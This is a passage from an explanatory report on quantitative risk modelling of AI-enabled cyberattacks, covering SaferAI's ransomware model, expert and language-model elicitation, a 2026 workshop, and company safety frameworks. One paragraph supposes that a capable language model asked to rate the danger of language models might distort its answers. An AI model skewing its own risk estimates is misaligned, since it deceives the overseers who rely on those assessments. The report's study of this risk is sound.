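| **Loss if it works** | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |

The assessor then turns each range into a probability distribution. A common choice for very uncertain quantities is the lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks a random value from each distribution, multiplies the three values to get an expected yearly loss, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. Half the results fall below $2 million (10 × 1% × $20 million).

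For independent lognormal quantities, a formula gives the same answer without a computer. Each range extends a factor of ten on either side of its middle value, and the range for their product extends by a factor of

$$10^{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}} \approx 54$$

so the expected loss is probably between $37,000 and $108 million a year. Multiplying the three low values and then the three high ones would give $2,000 to $2 billion. That is too wide, because independent quantities are seldom all extreme at once. It would be right if the three always rose and fell together. Something close to this could happen if someone published a powerful attack, since more people would try it, more would succeed, and each might steal more. A Bayesian network can include such links.

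The expected loss, which averages over the whole distribution, is about $38 million a year. This is 19 times the middle value because a few very costly combinations raise the average.

A matrix leaves out all of this. The middle values give roughly a 10% chance of a $20 million loss, which is risk level 4 in the workbook for probabilistic risk assessment. A second bank with the same middle values that had measured all three quantities to within a factor of 1.5 would also get a 4, but its expected loss would be only $2.2 million. A safeguard that stopped these attacks and cost $5 million a year would be well worth buying for the first bank but not for the second.

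The first bank could also use its simulation to decide what to investigate. If tests showed a success rate between 0.5% and 2%, its expected loss would fall to about $15.5 million, although the matrix would still give a 4.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI has applied this method to AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and governments. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, ranking attackers on a five-step scale from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. They kept combinations that were realistic, had been common and seemed likely to benefit from AI. After they removed near-duplicates, nine scenarios remained, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments.

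Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step in an attack. The researchers took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do.

They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. One scenario is about gangs of around ten people who break into small companies, steal their data, lock their computers and demand a ransom. The researchers started from an estimated 700 groups that carry out ransomware attacks, then assumed that 200 were gangs of this size, that 80 of those went after companies of the right size, that 32 both stole and locked data, and that about 10 got in through unpatched software. The baseline is then

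$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

for 10 gangs, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million of damage per success. A critic who thinks that 60 gangs both steal and lock data, not 32, can change that one number and see the result nearly double.

The researchers also checked the total against outside data. Their figures imply that all ransomware groups together collect about $600 million a year, and the research firm Chainalysis put the real total for 2024 at $813 million. This is reassuring, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is the cost of recovery.

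### From benchmark scores to dollars

To account for AI's effect on risk, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmark score is the starting point of a Bayesian network, so anyone can enter a new system's score and recalculate the risk.

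The benchmarks are sometimes a poor match for the quantities they are used to estimate. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom payments, partly because it includes encryption tasks.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range and a level of confidence for each, then revise them after a discussion. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's blog post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in five invented roles, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

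The language model also rated the ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison. These are the yearly losses calculated from its estimates:

| AI available to the attackers | Low (5%) | Most likely | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best systems of late 2025** | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| **A system that solves every task in both benchmarks** | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

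The $103 million is almost the same as the baseline, but AI could still add risk because the two figures measure different things. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The high estimate for late 2025 is about 200 times the low one. On the workbook's scale, near-certain losses of $103 million and $196 million are both level 4.

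The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound, and the experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total were much higher than the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The eight risk models that rely on the language model alone may therefore underestimate the risk.

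The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation for the decreases was that AI tools could slow down or mislead attackers who are already skilled. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. As with the two banks, narrowing a lopsided range lowers the expected loss even if the middle value stays the same, so part of the decrease is probably an artefact of the narrower ranges.

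The models assume that attackers can use AI without any safeguards and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### The 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, compares SaferAI's approach with one from the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley approach appears in the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

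SaferAI's models follow one kind of attack step by step and estimate the yearly loss. A company can use them to find the step where a safeguard would help most. The Berkeley model covers the wider system of causes, including what defenders do, and estimates the probability that a threat will cross a preset limit. This suits a regulator who has to decide whether to order an audit or a pause. Both approaches use Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley one relies more heavily on the links between causes, which take a lot of work to estimate. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attacks that lead to better defences, which lead to new kinds of attack.

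The paper isn't an outside review, because its authors include people who developed each approach. It does record several disagreements.

Some participants doubted that the available data justified complex models, which could give a "false sense of accuracy". Adding quantities to a model also adds possible links between them to estimate, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

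Participants also disagreed about using language models in place of experts. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and their time is expensive. But a language model estimating the danger of language models is judging systems much like itself, and a sufficiently capable one might have reasons to distort its answers. Professional forecasters are another option, though participants weren't sure their skill would carry over to such technical questions.

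None of the participants fully knew how to validate a risk model, since the catastrophes it describes haven't happened. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without one. The participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but most thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable system, should trigger an update.

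There was more agreement that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models might estimate yearly damage at $10 million and $500 million but identify the same one of three safeguards as reducing it most. A company could then choose that safeguard without knowing which damage estimate is right. The shared result is less reliable if both models omit the same factor. Jackson and colleagues also note that models built from selected scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

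### Do the numbers claim too much?

Critics of matrices, including Cox, want numbers because people can combine and check them and see the assumptions behind them. Nuclear power is their best precedent. As *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975. One of its advisers had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study met fierce criticism, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from seemingly minor events. The commission later set a limit of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

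SaferAI's models have produced a finding that a matrix couldn't. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher access rights than at moving from one computer to another. Attackers using the AI of late 2025 failed more often at moving between computers. If the estimates are right, a company that defends small businesses could use this to decide what to protect first.

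The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because engineers had failure rates for valves and pumps, and nobody has such rates for criminals. A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that experts would do better if researchers asked them directly for the total yearly damage. Their answers can allow for more people attacking once attacks become profitable, and for companies spending more on defence once losses mount. A fixed chain of multiplications leaves both out. The commenter added that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with the chain itself, and the researchers' model hides this.

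SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. They also cited older research that found splitting up a question improved the answers, though they weren't sure it applied here. They hope to ask both kinds of question and use the totals to correct the models. Comparing the two seems the right test, because if experts estimate $1 billion and the model gives $100 million, one of those estimates is missing something important.

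Defenders of levels raise a different objection, that a number for an unprecedented event suggests precision nobody has. This is a fair criticism of a single figure such as "$102 million", but a much weaker one of a range such as "$8.8 million to $1.75 billion", which shows how uncertain the estimate is. An assessor who calls a risk "low" is just as uncertain as one who gives a wide range, but the reader can't see the extent of that uncertainty.

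A range can still be too narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainties that someone thought to include. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were probably much too confident or too cautious.

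The objection is strongest for events with no history. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any increase due to AI still gives zero, so the assessor has to invent the number of future attackers. SaferAI's researchers say in the discussion that they are taking a more qualitative approach to scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

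### Broad bands

Semi-quantitative scales use bands such as "$1 million to $10 million a year", which are more precise than single words but less detailed than full distributions. Touzet and colleagues give the UK's National Risk Register as an example. Bands suit what the workshop participants hoped to do, which was to get at least the order of magnitude right.

A single band works only when the uncertainty fits inside it. The first bank's doesn't, but its assessor can spread the probability over several bands, much as the experts in the Delphi study spread their points over severity levels:

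| Expected loss per year | Probability |
|---|---|
| **Under $100,000** | 11% |
| **$100,000 to $1 million** | 28% |
| **$1 million to $10 million** | 36% |
| **$10 million to $100 million** | 20% |
| **Over $100 million** | 5% |

A board can read this table without knowing what a lognormal distribution is. The table also helps the board judge the $38 million average, about four-fifths of which comes from the 5% chance in the bottom row. The assessor knows least about that row, and a different curve through the same 90% range could change the average a lot, though it would change the bands much less.

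Experts convened by the Oxford AI governance group in 2025 recommended defining risk tiers by numbers where possible, then by scenarios, and by capabilities only as a last resort. Caputo and colleagues advise companies to use numerical estimates for any risk they can model. Cyberattacks are a good candidate because organisations already report many incidents, and because AI will probably cause small harms before large ones, giving modellers data. Some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may never suit numerical estimates. Where estimates would be too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios, with the full harm as the top tier and partial versions of it below.

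The memo doesn't specify how large an error bar is too large. SaferAI's ransomware estimate spans a factor of 200, even in the field the memo describes as most suitable. That range may still be acceptable if all of it is below the company's limit, while a range of only a factor of three may be too wide if the limit falls inside it. A company should therefore check whether the range leaves its decision unclear before giving up on numbers.

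Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers at the borders between tiers. The buffers should be larger where measurement is poorer and the harm is more severe. If the bank's limit were an expected loss of $50 million a year, then without a buffer its estimate of $38 million would pass. But because the range extends to $108 million, the bank should treat the limit as crossed.

### Measurable limits in company frameworks

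A company can compare a risk estimate with a limit only if it has set a limit. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies scored lowest on the part of the assessment that covers risk limits and how to measure them. A company that copied all the best practices in that part would still have scored only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Companies can copy committees and audits from other industries, but not yet a reliable way to measure the risk of a new AI model.

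The scores assess only companies' written commitments, and they measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. SaferAI, which also develops numerical risk models, gives companies credit for defining risk in measurable terms. Someone who thinks such numbers are premature would score the same frameworks less harshly.

California law gives AI companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a promise to avoid "severe" risks is harder to violate than a promise to keep the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss below 0.1%. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the same law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which quantifies severity but not likelihood.

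The scores apply to the frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025. Anthropic has since moved to version 3 of its policy, so its 34% doesn't apply to the rules behind its 2026 risk reports.
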